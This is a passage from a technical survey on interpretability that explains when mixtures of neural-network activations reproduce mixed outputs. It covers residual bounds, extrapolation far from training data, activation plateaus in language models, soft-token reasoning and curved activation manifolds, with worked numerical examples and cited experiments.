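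The residual also depends heavily on outliers, because extreme points define a hull. If we add a single reference at (6, 6) to the triangle, the point (2, 2) falls inside the hull and its residual drops from 1.41 to zero, even though the new reference is 5.66 away from it. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses a similar weakness in other distance-based detectors. For each coordinate, it sets a limit on how far training representations may lie from the average and moves more extreme values back to that limit. The same step could keep a few odd examples from greatly enlarging the hull.

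Detectors can also show examples along with their warnings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) retrieves the nearest training examples from the predicted class and from each other class. A user can then see whether an input resembles nothing in the training data or falls between two familiar classes. Its detection scores matched or exceeded those of the best existing methods.

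*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of a residual to gradients. It takes the gradient of the loss for a test output, which shows how changing each of the model's weights would affect the loss, and rebuilds it from the gradients of a few training examples. The remaining error measures how relevant those examples are. Because the coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one, this error is the distance to the span of those examples' gradients, not to their hull.

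### Avoiding actions the data don't support

The clearest evidence that large residuals can accompany bad results comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to act from recorded decisions without trying anything out. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict how well an action will turn out. For each of many candidate actions, their controller rebuilds the last hidden representation as a mixture of the representations of recorded decisions, then averages the outcomes of those decisions with the same weights. From the candidates with relatively small residuals, it picks the one with the highest average.

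They tested this on a simulated pendulum, using recordings from two versions of the system, one of which reversed the controls. The controller usually sampled 100 candidate actions at each step. The total reward depended strongly on how many candidates the residual filter let through:

| Share of candidates kept | Total reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 30% | −2 |
| 50% | −1 |
| 90% | −503 |
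| 100% | −853 |

The recorded behavior averaged −246, so without the filter the controller did much worse than the behavior it learned from. These scores measure what happened to the pendulum, so they are evidence about wrong predictions as well as poor descriptions of the network.

The effect may be smaller when explaining a single prediction, such as one for a patient at a clinic, because patients are not selected by a search for high scores. The controller does search for the highest score, so it tends to choose unsupported actions whose nearest mixture happens to contain very successful decisions.

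The filter keeps a fixed share of the candidates, so some will pass even if the data support none of them. The bound doesn't cover all of the controller's error. The controller averages recorded outcomes, and their average equals the network's output at the mixture only if the network predicts those outcomes exactly.

### What networks do far from their data

The possible error of a hull-based approximation also depends on how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Two well-known findings about this behavior seem to conflict.

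A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, is made up of affine functions, each covering one region of the input space. Far enough from the origin in a fixed direction, the units stop switching on or off, so the output changes linearly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that predictions became close to linear almost immediately outside the training range. The straight lines they fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99.

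They also proved that the slope settles with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks under idealized training, but experiments showed the same pattern at other depths and widths. These networks therefore can't continue most curved functions, such as a quadratic, beyond the training data. They can continue a linear function if the training data cover every direction from the origin, but they often failed to when some input coordinates in the training data were always positive or never varied.

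In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions drifted toward a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, which is the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier and the average target for a network trained on squared error.

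Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions that familiar representations occupy. Unfamiliar representations have smaller components in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

Predictions did not always drift toward the constant. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger representations than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a model that estimated age from photographs drifted toward the constant when the images were blurry, but the model predicted higher ages when the images contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

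### How the two findings fit together

The two groups mean different things by "far". Xu and colleagues increase the input's length without changing its direction. Kang and colleagues rotate, blur or redraw images, which changes their content but keeps the pixel values within the usual range.

Both patterns can occur in the same network. Kang and colleagues' theory starts from ReLU networks without biases, in which doubling the input doubles the output. The output is therefore linear along every ray from the origin, but the slope is close to zero in directions the weights barely respond to. An unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness can produce an output close to zero, even though multiplying its pixel values by a large enough factor would produce a large output.

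*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also concludes that both findings are correct in their own settings. It notes that normalization layers limit activations and that softmax outputs can't diverge. But bounded softmax outputs alone don't explain a drift toward the average. If the logits of two classes grow as (2t, 0), the probability of the first class rises from 88% at t = 1 to 99.995% at t = 5, so a network whose logits grow linearly becomes increasingly certain.

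The two patterns affect a mixture of references very differently. If the representation grows along a straight line, the approximation gets steadily worse, but the residual also grows, which makes the problem easy to detect. In the triangle example, as the new point moves outward from (2, 2) to (10, 10), the nearest mixture stays at (1, 1). The approximation for the readout 3h₁ − h₂ therefore stays at 2, while the true output rises from 4 to 20 and the residual grows from 1.41 to 12.7.

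If the representation shrinks toward zero instead, the residual levels off at the distance from the origin to the hull, which is at most the length of the shortest reference representation. Suppose a ten-class network represents the classes by ten perpendicular vectors of length L. The point of their hull nearest to the origin is the equal mixture of all ten, which is only 0.32L away. If the readout treats the classes symmetrically, this mixture gives every class the same logit, and so does a representation of zero, which leaves only the biases. The mixture would then match the network's probabilities exactly, although the prediction contains no information about the input.

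In this example, the ten equal weights and the low confidence would alert a careful user. A network that predicts a single number gives no such warning. *Exactness at Inference* argues that an output that drifts to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than one that diverges, because users are less likely to question a plausible middling value.

Designers can sometimes use the drift. Kang and colleagues trained a network on a ten-class image task to predict the reward for each possible answer. The right class earned 1, a wrong class −4, and declining to answer 0. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As they added noise to the images, the network's predictions approached these values and it declined more often. In their wider comparison, a standard classifier almost never declined.

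*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyzes infinitely wide networks and concludes that a single layer-normalization step keeps predictions stable far from the training data. Normalization can also limit the residual. If every representation has length R after the step, no two are more than 2R apart, so the residual can't exceed 2R however extreme the input is.

Stable predictions can still be wrong, and errors can begin close to the training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, using features that describe how its output responds to changes in its weights. The trained digits formed separate clusters, while the digits 5 to 9 remained entangled. In an extrapolation test, predictions were inaccurate even for new inputs near the training distribution and worsened farther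 away.

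## Mixing activations at earlier layers

If we cut a network before its last hidden layer, the readout contains nonlinear layers, so the proof that logits mix exactly no longer applies. The gap between the output at a mixture and the same mixture of the references' outputs then depends on how sharply the readout curves and how far apart the references are.

### A bound from curvature

Suppose a single logit l(h) varies smoothly with the representation h. Let M be the largest absolute value of its second derivative along any straight line among the references. For an affine readout, M is zero.

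Write m = Σwᵢhᵢ for the mixture. Taylor's theorem describes the logit at each reference in terms of its value and gradient at m:

l(hᵢ) = l(m) + ∇l(m) · (hᵢ − m) + eᵢ, where |eᵢ| ≤ (M/2)‖hᵢ − m‖².

Now average these equations with the weights wᵢ. Because m is the weighted average of the references, the differences hᵢ − m average to zero and the gradient term disappears. Only the errors remain:

|Σwᵢl(hᵢ) − l(m)| ≤ (M/2) · Σwᵢ‖hᵢ − m‖².

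The sum on the right is the weighted squared spread of the references. The midpoint of two references a distance D apart is D/2 from each, so the sum is D²/4 and the bound is MD²/8. Doubling D therefore quadruples the bound.

For some readouts, the gap equals the bound. In the toy network whose readout is the squared distance from the center, M is 2. The three references each lie at a distance of 1 from the center, which is their equal mixture, so the bound is 1. The references' outputs average 1 and the output at the center is 0, so the gap is also 1.

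A corpus residual of zero at the last layer guarantees that the mixture reproduces the logits, but at an earlier layer the mixture can still be wrong if the references are far apart. In the plane example, D alone and an equal mixture of B and C both rebuild the point (2, 2). With a curved readout, using D alone is still exact, but B and C are 5.66 apart, so averaging their outputs can be wrong by as much as 4M. This gives anyone explaining predictions from an earlier layer a reason to prefer nearby references, even when distant ones rebuild the representation equally well.

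The bound is less useful for estimating the size of the error, because M can grow very quickly with depth. By the chain rule, the second derivative of two composed layers includes the later layer's second derivative multiplied by the square of the earlier layer's slope. Suppose every layer has a slope of at most 2 and a second derivative of at most 1. The limit on the second derivative is then 6 for two layers, 28 for three and about 524,000 for ten. Real layers are unlikely to all reach their limits at once, so the actual error has to be measured.

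### References that share a linear region

A readout made only of affine maps and ReLU units is not smooth, but it is exactly affine across all representations that turn on the same units. These representations form a *linear region*, also called a polytope.

If all the references lie in one linear region, the output at their mixture exactly equals the mixture of their outputs. Consider a unit in the first layer of the readout that is on at every reference. Its input is an affine function of h, so its input at the mixture is a weighted average of positive numbers, and the unit stays on. Units that are off at every reference stay off for the same reason. The next layer's inputs are then also affine functions of h, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output.

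At earlier layers, the weights must be non-negative, because a combination with negative weights can fall outside the region its references share. An affine readout does not require this.

If two references lie on opposite sides of a crease, where a unit switches, the error at their midpoint is at most sD/4. Here D is the distance between the references, and s is the change in slope at the crease along the line joining them. The absolute value function reaches this limit for references at −1 and 1, which are 2 apart. Its slope changes by 2 at zero, so the error is 1.

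In transformers, the output from mixed activations rarely matches the mixture of the outputs exactly. Attention and normalization are not piecewise linear, and many models replace ReLU with a smooth function, such as GELU in GPT-2. For these models, the question is how large the gap is in practice.

### Plateaus and jumps between two prompts

In an early experiment on GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*) rotated the residual stream after the first layer toward random directions. When they started from the activations of real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random starting points had no such *activation plateau*. The researchers warned that the explanation could be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unusual activations.

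Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved along straight lines between two real activations, so every state they tested was a mixture. They used two families of language models, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). The procedure has three steps:

1. Run two prompts and record their activations, A and B, after the first layer at the last token.
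2. Run the first prompt again, replacing A with A + α(B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how far the residual stream after the last layer has moved from its original position, as a share of how far it moves when α = 1.

If the last-layer vectors mixed exactly, this relative distance would equal α and its graph would be a straight line. Otherwise, its difference from α gives a lower bound on the mixing error, as a fraction of the distance between the two outputs. Suppose the relative distance is 0.05 at α = 0.3. The mixture of the two outputs is 30% of the way from the first to the second, so the actual output differs from the mixture by at least 25% of the distance between those two outputs.

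A straight graph is weaker evidence because it shows distance but not direction. If the two outputs are (0, 0) and (1, 0), a halfway output of (0, 0.5) has the correct relative distance of 0.5 but is 0.71 away from the mixture, (0.5, 0).

Janiak and colleagues first wrote six pairs of prompts for the smallest Qwen2 model, with the prompts in each pair differing only in the last word. One dissimilar pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For the three dissimilar pairs, the output hardly changed at first as the mixture shifted from one prompt's activations to the other's, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar pattern, so the effect also appeared in parts of the output vector that the final readout uses.

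For the three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the graphs were nearly straight. The researchers take this as a sign that similar prompts share a *stable region*, where small changes to the activation hardly affect the output.

But the curvature bound could explain this more simply. Over a short distance D, the change in the output is normally proportional to D, while the mixing error is at most proportional to D². Any smooth network therefore looks linear between two activations that are close enough together. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar and dissimilar prompts whose activations are equally far apart. The contrast was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

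### The effect of size and training

The larger experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In both model families, the median curve was sharper for larger models.

In these pairs, the earlier words differ too, but the experiment replaces only the vector at the last position. When α = 1, the model combines the second prompt's activation at the last position with the first prompt's activations at the other positions, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary run. The experiment still tests mixing in the sense used so far, with the other positions held fixed, but it doesn't show what would happen if we mixed two whole prompts.

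Training had a similar effect to model size. The OLMo models gave nearly straight curves with random weights, and the jump became steeper during training. This steepening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The plateaus therefore come from training rather than from the transformer's nonlinear layers alone, and they make the readout less faithful to mixtures.

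A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs had jumps or that each jump was sharper. To look more closely, Janiak and colleagues took three activations in OLMo-7B and mapped the output across the plane through them, coloring each point by how similar its output was to the three original outputs. At the start of training, the colors blended smoothly. Later, patches of nearly solid color formed and the borders between them sharpened. In some maps, existing patches seemed to split.

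If three references lie in the same patch of such a map, mixing their activations produces almost the same mixture of their outputs, but only because those outputs are almost identical. Any other weights would work just as well, so we can't use an accurate reconstruction of the output to judge whether the weights are meaningful. If the references lie in different patches, most mixtures produce roughly the output of one reference, and near a border a small change in the weights can switch the output to that of another.

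Most of these experiments mixed activations after the first layer. In a check on Qwen2-1.5B, mixing after the seventh layer gave smoother curves, but they still had a clear jump near the middle.

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They don't explain the exception, and it may not apply to all Gemma models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated activations instead of moving them in straight lines, which could also explain why their Gemma results differ.

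Stable regions seem to be far larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates (units that control how much of another unit's signal passes) in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had opposite signs at the two ends of a line. Hundreds or thousands did, although the output usually jumped only once along the line. This evidence is indirect, since nobody measured the size of a region, but it suggests that we can realistically require references in these models to share a stable region, though not a linear one.

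### Where the plateaus come from

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) recorded the activations after each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the mixing and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

Mild distortions can add up across layers. Suppose each layer turns a mixture with a share t of the second reference into one with a share of 3t² − 2t³. This function leaves shares of 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and changes other shares only modestly. A share of 30% falls to 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after four, when the mixture is almost entirely the first reference. The slope at the midpoint rises from 1.5 after one layer to about 5 after four.

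The midpoint stays at one half throughout, so in this idealized case someone who tested only half-and-half mixtures would conclude that mixing worked perfectly. Real boundaries need not lie exactly halfway, but the example shows why an experiment should test mixtures along the whole line.

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which part of a layer was responsible for the plateaus by holding either the attention outputs or the outputs of the feedforward blocks (MLPs) at their averages over the line. Fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference.

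The plateaus can occur without a normalization step. They were almost identical in the version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without normalization. Normalization had been a plausible cause because it amplifies changes in direction when a vector is short, and averaging two vectors produces a shorter one. The fine-tuned model started from one that had normalization, so its MLPs may have learned to reproduce part of the effect.

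The MLPs' sensitivity to their inputs also spiked at the boundary, and more of their neurons switched between positive and negative outputs there. This is consistent with the account of ReLU networks in which mixing fails where units switch. These experiments used one model and mostly pairs of prompts already known to have a plateau, so they are better evidence of how a plateau forms than of how common plateaus are.

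### Basins around natural activations

A plateau could be a general feature of the space or something specific to the activations that text produces. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B by comparing natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones:

- *Norm-matched* activations point in random directions but have lengths like those of natural activations.
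- *Shuffled* activations take each coordinate from a randomly chosen natural activation, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but not the relationships between coordinates.
- *Gaussian* activations are random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

The researchers moved activations around circles centered on the origin, not along straight lines. For an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, the path is

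γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. They passed every point of the circle through one or more layers and measured two things. *Norm growth* is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. *Speed* is how fast the output moves as the angle θ changes. A zone of low speed surrounded by higher speeds is a *basin*, in which the layers pull nearby activations together relative to their surroundings.

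Norm growth alone often distinguished natural activations from synthetic ones. Natural activations usually grew slightly, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. The researchers interpret this as error correction.

The comparison most relevant to mixing used circles that pass through two activations. Over several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama, two natural activations were usually in separate basins divided by a barrier of high speed. Pairs of shuffled or Gaussian activations generally shared one basin.

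Finlayson and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well each quantity separated natural from synthetic activations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. It is 0.5 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one.

| Model | Norm growth at the best layer, Gaussian | Barrier height, Gaussian | Barrier height, shuffled |
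|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The norm-growth figures are the highest among the layers tested. Some layers did much worse, and the last one tested in Qwen scored 0.478 against Gaussian activations, no better than guessing. The barrier figures come from a fresh set of 128 natural pairs. Speed through a single layer didn't distinguish the two kinds of activation, which agrees with Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that the effect builds up over several layers.

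Gaussian activations with the same covariance did not have these barriers, so the barriers must depend on more than which directions vary most in the data.

### What a circle can say about a straight line

Mixtures of two activations of equal length lie on the straight line between them, inside the circular arc that joins them, so they are shorter than the original activations.

A mixture of two activations can be considerably shorter than either one. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either. Janiak and colleagues, however, expect most straight lines between activations to stay close to a sphere because the space has so many dimensions. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of shortening in LLaDA-8B, a model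 that writes text by filling in masked positions. The model's input vector for a mask was nearly perpendicular to the average vector of the most likely tokens, and an equal mixture of the two was shorter than both at 99.4% of positions.

Researchers who want to change only an activation's direction therefore have a good reason to control its length. Finlayson and colleagues also found straight paths awkward because the activations became very long at the far ends, where the layers' effect approached adding a constant vector. Shinkle and Heimersheim likewise rotated between activations and adjusted the length separately.

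Circular paths can still show that a readout isn't affine. An affine map turns a circle into an ellipse (or something flatter), and the speed along an ellipse is lowest at points exactly 180° apart. So if the readout changes slowly around each of two activations less than 180° apart and quickly between them, it can't be affine. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers of this kind, which is evidence that the layers in between fail to preserve some mixtures. These barriers don't measure the size of the error on the chord. Janiak and colleagues' straight lines are better evidence for that, and they show the same pattern of slow, fast and slow.

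Basins also affect how a network processes artificial activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built such activations by combining entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, imitating the statistics of real ones. Some resembled real activations in their sensitivity to certain changes, but they didn't have plateaus around them. A network can therefore process an artificial activation differently from one produced by text, even when its dictionary entries are combined in a realistic way.

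### Are some directions special?

One proposed reason for the plateaus is that networks store more concepts, or *features*, than they have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap slightly, so each active feature adds faint noise to the others. The network would need to suppress this noise while still responding to real changes.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a prediction of this theory. If a network suppresses noise but responds to features, a push along a single feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long push split between two features. They estimated feature directions from differences between average activations, for example between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations at an early layer toward one direction, another, or combinations of the two, and recorded how far they could rotate the activations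 before the output changed substantially.

An exponent p summarizes the results. The response is assumed to depend on the sum of the push's components along the features, each raised to the power p. When p = 2, only the push's overall length matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. When p is larger, a push concentrated on one feature has more effect than a push of the same length divided among several. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for 318 pairs of estimated feature directions and 2.02 for random directions. The estimates for the other five models were also above 2.

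The difference is small. With p = 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, a push split evenly between them has to be only about 5% longer than a push along one of them to have the same effect. The researchers think the true exponent may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In an artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features.

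They also acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Networks may have learned to be robust, or natural activations may lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving anything slightly off it back onto it. Heimersheim is now less confident in the 2024 finding that directions toward other real activations are unusually sensitive, because a later study showed that the choice of baseline could explain much of the difference. The mixing failures don't depend on which explanation is right.

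### Mixed token embeddings

The earliest place to mix is the input. A language model looks up a vector, or *embedding*, for each token. Researchers can instead feed the model a weighted average of several embeddings, which makes the whole network the readout.

In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) used mixing to write several drafts of a sentence at once. At each step, they gave Llama-2-7B the average embedding of the drafts' latest tokens, weighted by the drafts' probabilities. They compared the model's output for this average with the same weighted average of its outputs for the separate drafts. Over the first ten steps, the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.6 on average, which they considered linear enough for short drafts.

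A cosine similarity of 0.6 is a loose match, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 89% of their length. The method worked better than you might expect from this figure because it discarded incoherent drafts using statistics on short word sequences. The similarity started at 1, fell over the first few layers and then partly recovered, so agreement can be worse in the middle of a network than at its end.

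Other researchers use mixed embeddings for reasoning. In a method called Soft Thinking, a model averages the embeddings of the most likely tokens at each reasoning step, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the result as its next input instead of choosing one token. Supporters hoped that this *soft token* would let a model follow several lines of thought in parallel.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, concluded that a model given a soft token mainly follows the token with the most weight in it. They examined nearly a million reasoning steps of the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. At each step, they compared the model's prediction after the soft token with its predictions after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The soft token's prediction was usually almost identical to the most likely token's, and often nearly as different as possible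 from the second most likely token's.

This alone is weak evidence about mixing, because most soft tokens are hardly mixed. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured how spread out the weights were in the same model and found an average entropy of 0.18, about that of a 95–5 split between two tokens. Even if outputs mixed perfectly, a 95–5 mixture would usually behave much like the heavier token.

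In a second, more informative test, Wu and colleagues picked steps where the two leading tokens pointed to different continuations and set the weights to 60% and 40%. They then converted the activations at each layer into token predictions, a technique called the *logit lens*. Both continuations became more visible during the first two or three layers, but then the first steadily took over and the second faded.

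Some of this advantage could come from softmax, which exaggerates the larger weight even when logits mix exactly. But with exact mixing, the second continuation would still rank second if each token favored its own continuation equally strongly. In Wu and colleagues' test, the second continuation's tokens increasingly dropped out of the ten highest-ranked predictions, which suggests that mixing fails inside the network.

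Language models do not always treat a mixed embedding as one of its parts. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) asked models questions about a blend of the embeddings for "cats" and "dogs". The models treated it as an animal, and whether they said it meows depended on the blend's position between the two words. Mixing predicts the animal answer, since cats and dogs are both animals. The meowing answer fits either a gradual change or a jump between the two words. When the researchers asked the models to repeat the word in a similar blend of "apples" and "bananas", no unrelated token stood out.

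Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 candidate tokens equal weights, so that no token was heaviest. In the middle layers, the activations still became nearly identical to those for the most likely token alone. The mixed embedding couldn't have indicated which token that was, because the weights were equal. The information probably came from the rest of the text, which the model had used to predict that token. Context may therefore override the weights, which would be a serious problem for interpreting them as shares of an explanation.

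With equal mixtures of three tokens, QwQ-32B still solved 94% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97% when it reasoned in ordinary words, but its reasoning was about a quarter longer.

The researchers then gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. In the last layers, its predictions became concentrated on a few tokens, however many tokens they had mixed. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the predictions stayed spread out. The concentration developed gradually during training, much as the plateaus did in OLMo. These results show that training taught the network to turn an ambiguous input into a definite prediction, though that prediction may not correspond to any one of the mixed tokens.

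## Straight lines through curved families of representations

Some families of concepts have an order, such as the days of the week, people's ages or the possible averages of a list of numbers. The representations of a family like this often lie along a curve, or on a curved surface if the family varies in two ways. Researchers call this curve or surface an *activation manifold*. A mixture of two representations lies on the straight line between them, which generally leaves the manifold, so the mixture usually doesn't represent another member of the family.

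The gap is larger for members that are farther apart. If we place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of Monday and Tuesday is 0.10 from the circle, while the midpoint of Monday and Thursday is 0.78 from it.

Leaving the curve doesn't have to break the mixing property. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix,

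φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t),

where the first coordinate gives t exactly. The midpoint between t = 0 and t = 2π is (π, 1, 0). A readout that returns the first coordinate gives π there, which is the correct mixture. But the helix itself passes through (π, −1, 0) at that value, two units away. The mixing property therefore differs from *naturalness*, which is how closely the outputs at edited activations resemble those that the network produces for real inputs.

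### Curves in activations and in outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues ran the weekday experiment from the first section and three others on Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token's activations at layer 28, about three layers before the output. In the other three, the model had to give a month, a letter or an age, for example by answering "How old is Bob?" when Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older.

They kept only the 64 directions in which the activations varied most (the principal components) and drew a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer. They fitted a second curve to the model's average outputs, which give a probability for each possible answer and one for all unrelated tokens combined. The weekdays and months formed loops in both spaces, while the letters and ages formed open curves.

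They then checked whether answers that were far apart along one curve were also far apart along the other. For comparison, they replaced the distance along the activation curve with the straight-line distance:

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

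The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order in which the curve passes through the average activations. Suppose the averages for all the ages were perpendicular to one another and equally long, so that every pair was equally far apart. A curve through them in order of age would still be about ten times as long from 20 to 30 as from 20 to 21. The same would be true of a curve through the outputs, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. The weekday and month results are more informative, because there the order came from the activations.

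### Fifty steps from one answer to another

Wurgaft and colleagues next moved the activation from one answer's average to another's, either in a straight line or along the fitted curve. They put the activation from each of 50 points on each path into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs at each point. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, without the jumps seen on straight paths.

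To measure naturalness, they used the *Bhattacharyya distance* between two distributions p and q,

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero if the distributions are identical. At each of the 50 points, they measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the output curve, and then added up the 50 distances. Lower scores are more natural:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
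|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths scored about 2.8 times better on average, but the two methods also replaced different amounts of the activation. The straight path replaced the whole vector, while the curved path replaced only the 64 principal components and left the rest of each prompt's activation unchanged.

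This difference shouldn't matter for weekdays and letters. Those tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, whose representations can vary around their average in at most 48 and 47 independent directions, so the principal components capture all the variation between prompts. The difference could matter more for ages, which had 909 prompts.

### What the score says about mixing

The naturalness score doesn't penalize jumps. If the output stayed exactly at the usual answer for Monday and then switched instantly to the usual answer for Thursday, every point would lie on the output curve and the score would be zero. A path gets a high score when many of its steps produce outputs unlike any natural one, which can also happen when the outputs are true mixtures of two natural outputs.

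If probabilities mixed exactly and the outputs at the two ends, p and q, lay on the output curve, the score could be at most about 7.5. To see this, let m = (1 − t)p + tq be the output a fraction t of the way from the first end to the second. Each mᵢ is at least (1 − t)pᵢ, so Σ√(mᵢpᵢ) is at least √(1 − t), and the distance from m to p is at most −½ log(1 − t). Similarly, the distance from m to q is at most −½ log t. Adding the smaller of these two bounds over 50 points gives the maximum.

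Three of the four straight-path scores are below this limit, so they don't rule out exact mixing of probabilities. The score for ages, 13.49, is well above it. The outputs at the two ends may already have been off the curve, which would raise the limit. If they were as far off as the average point on the curved path, the limit would be about 12.7, still below 13.49. For ages, straight paths probably produced outputs worse than a blend of the outputs at the two ends.

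The weekday score of 0.93 seems too low for exact mixing. If the model were nearly certain of each day, an exact mixture of two non-adjacent days would score close to 7.5. Neighboring days would score about zero, because the output curve passes through blends of neighbors. A third of all pairs are neighbors, so the average would be about 5. The model's natural outputs are less certain than that, which would lower the average, but the observed score still suggests that the output switched from one day to the other more abruptly than a mixture would.

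### Skipped days and unrelated tokens

As the first section noted, a jump between non-adjacent days is unnatural but consistent with mixing probabilities. The prediction from logit mixing depends on the shape of the outputs. Suppose the readout for the ideal circle of weekdays gives each day a logit of 10 times the cosine of its angle from the activation, times the activation's length. At Monday's own position, Monday gets 96%. At the midpoint of Monday and Thursday, the logits are exactly the average of the two sets, and Tuesday and Wednesday get 40% each, while Monday and Thursday get only 9% each. Along a straight path across this circle, the most likely day would change in weekday order, even though the path passes far from the curve.

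Real outputs may fall off differently. Suppose that when the answer is Monday, the model gives Monday 95%, each adjacent day 1.4%, each day two steps away 0.09%, each day three steps away 0.01%, and unrelated tokens 2% in total. Suppose the output for Thursday has the same shape and the same probabilities for the unrelated tokens. The two kinds of mixing then predict very different midpoints:

| Midpoint of Monday and Thursday | Monday and Thursday (each) | Tuesday and Wednesday (each) | Unrelated tokens |
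|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing probabilities | 47.5% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Mixing logits | 19.5% | 7.1% | 40% |

Exact logit mixing raises the probability of the unrelated tokens from 2% to 40%, twice that of any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues sometimes saw the same pattern near the midpoint. As in the earlier three-class example, the geometric mean is low for both leading answers, but it does not lower the probability of the unrelated tokens because they are equally unlikely in both outputs.

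In general, if unrelated tokens have the same total probability u in both outputs, divided among them in the same way, they overtake Monday at the midpoint when

u > √(pq),

where p is Monday's probability when the answer is Monday, and q is its probability when the answer is Thursday. With p = 95% and q = 0.01%, a u of just 1% is enough. If individual unrelated tokens have different probabilities in the two outputs, the effect is smaller.

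Logit mixing could therefore account for much or even all of the surge. How much depends on the value of q and on how the last few layers and the normalization step distort the logits. Measuring this would require averaging the logits from the two ends and comparing them with the model's logits along the line, whereas the naturalness score compares the outputs only with the natural curve.

A sudden switch in probability is equally ambiguous, because softmax exaggerates the larger mixing weight. If the model is 99% sure at each end, mixing logits gives Monday a probability of 91% a quarter of the way along, while mixing probabilities gives about 75%. The plateaus described in the previous section could make the switch even sharper.

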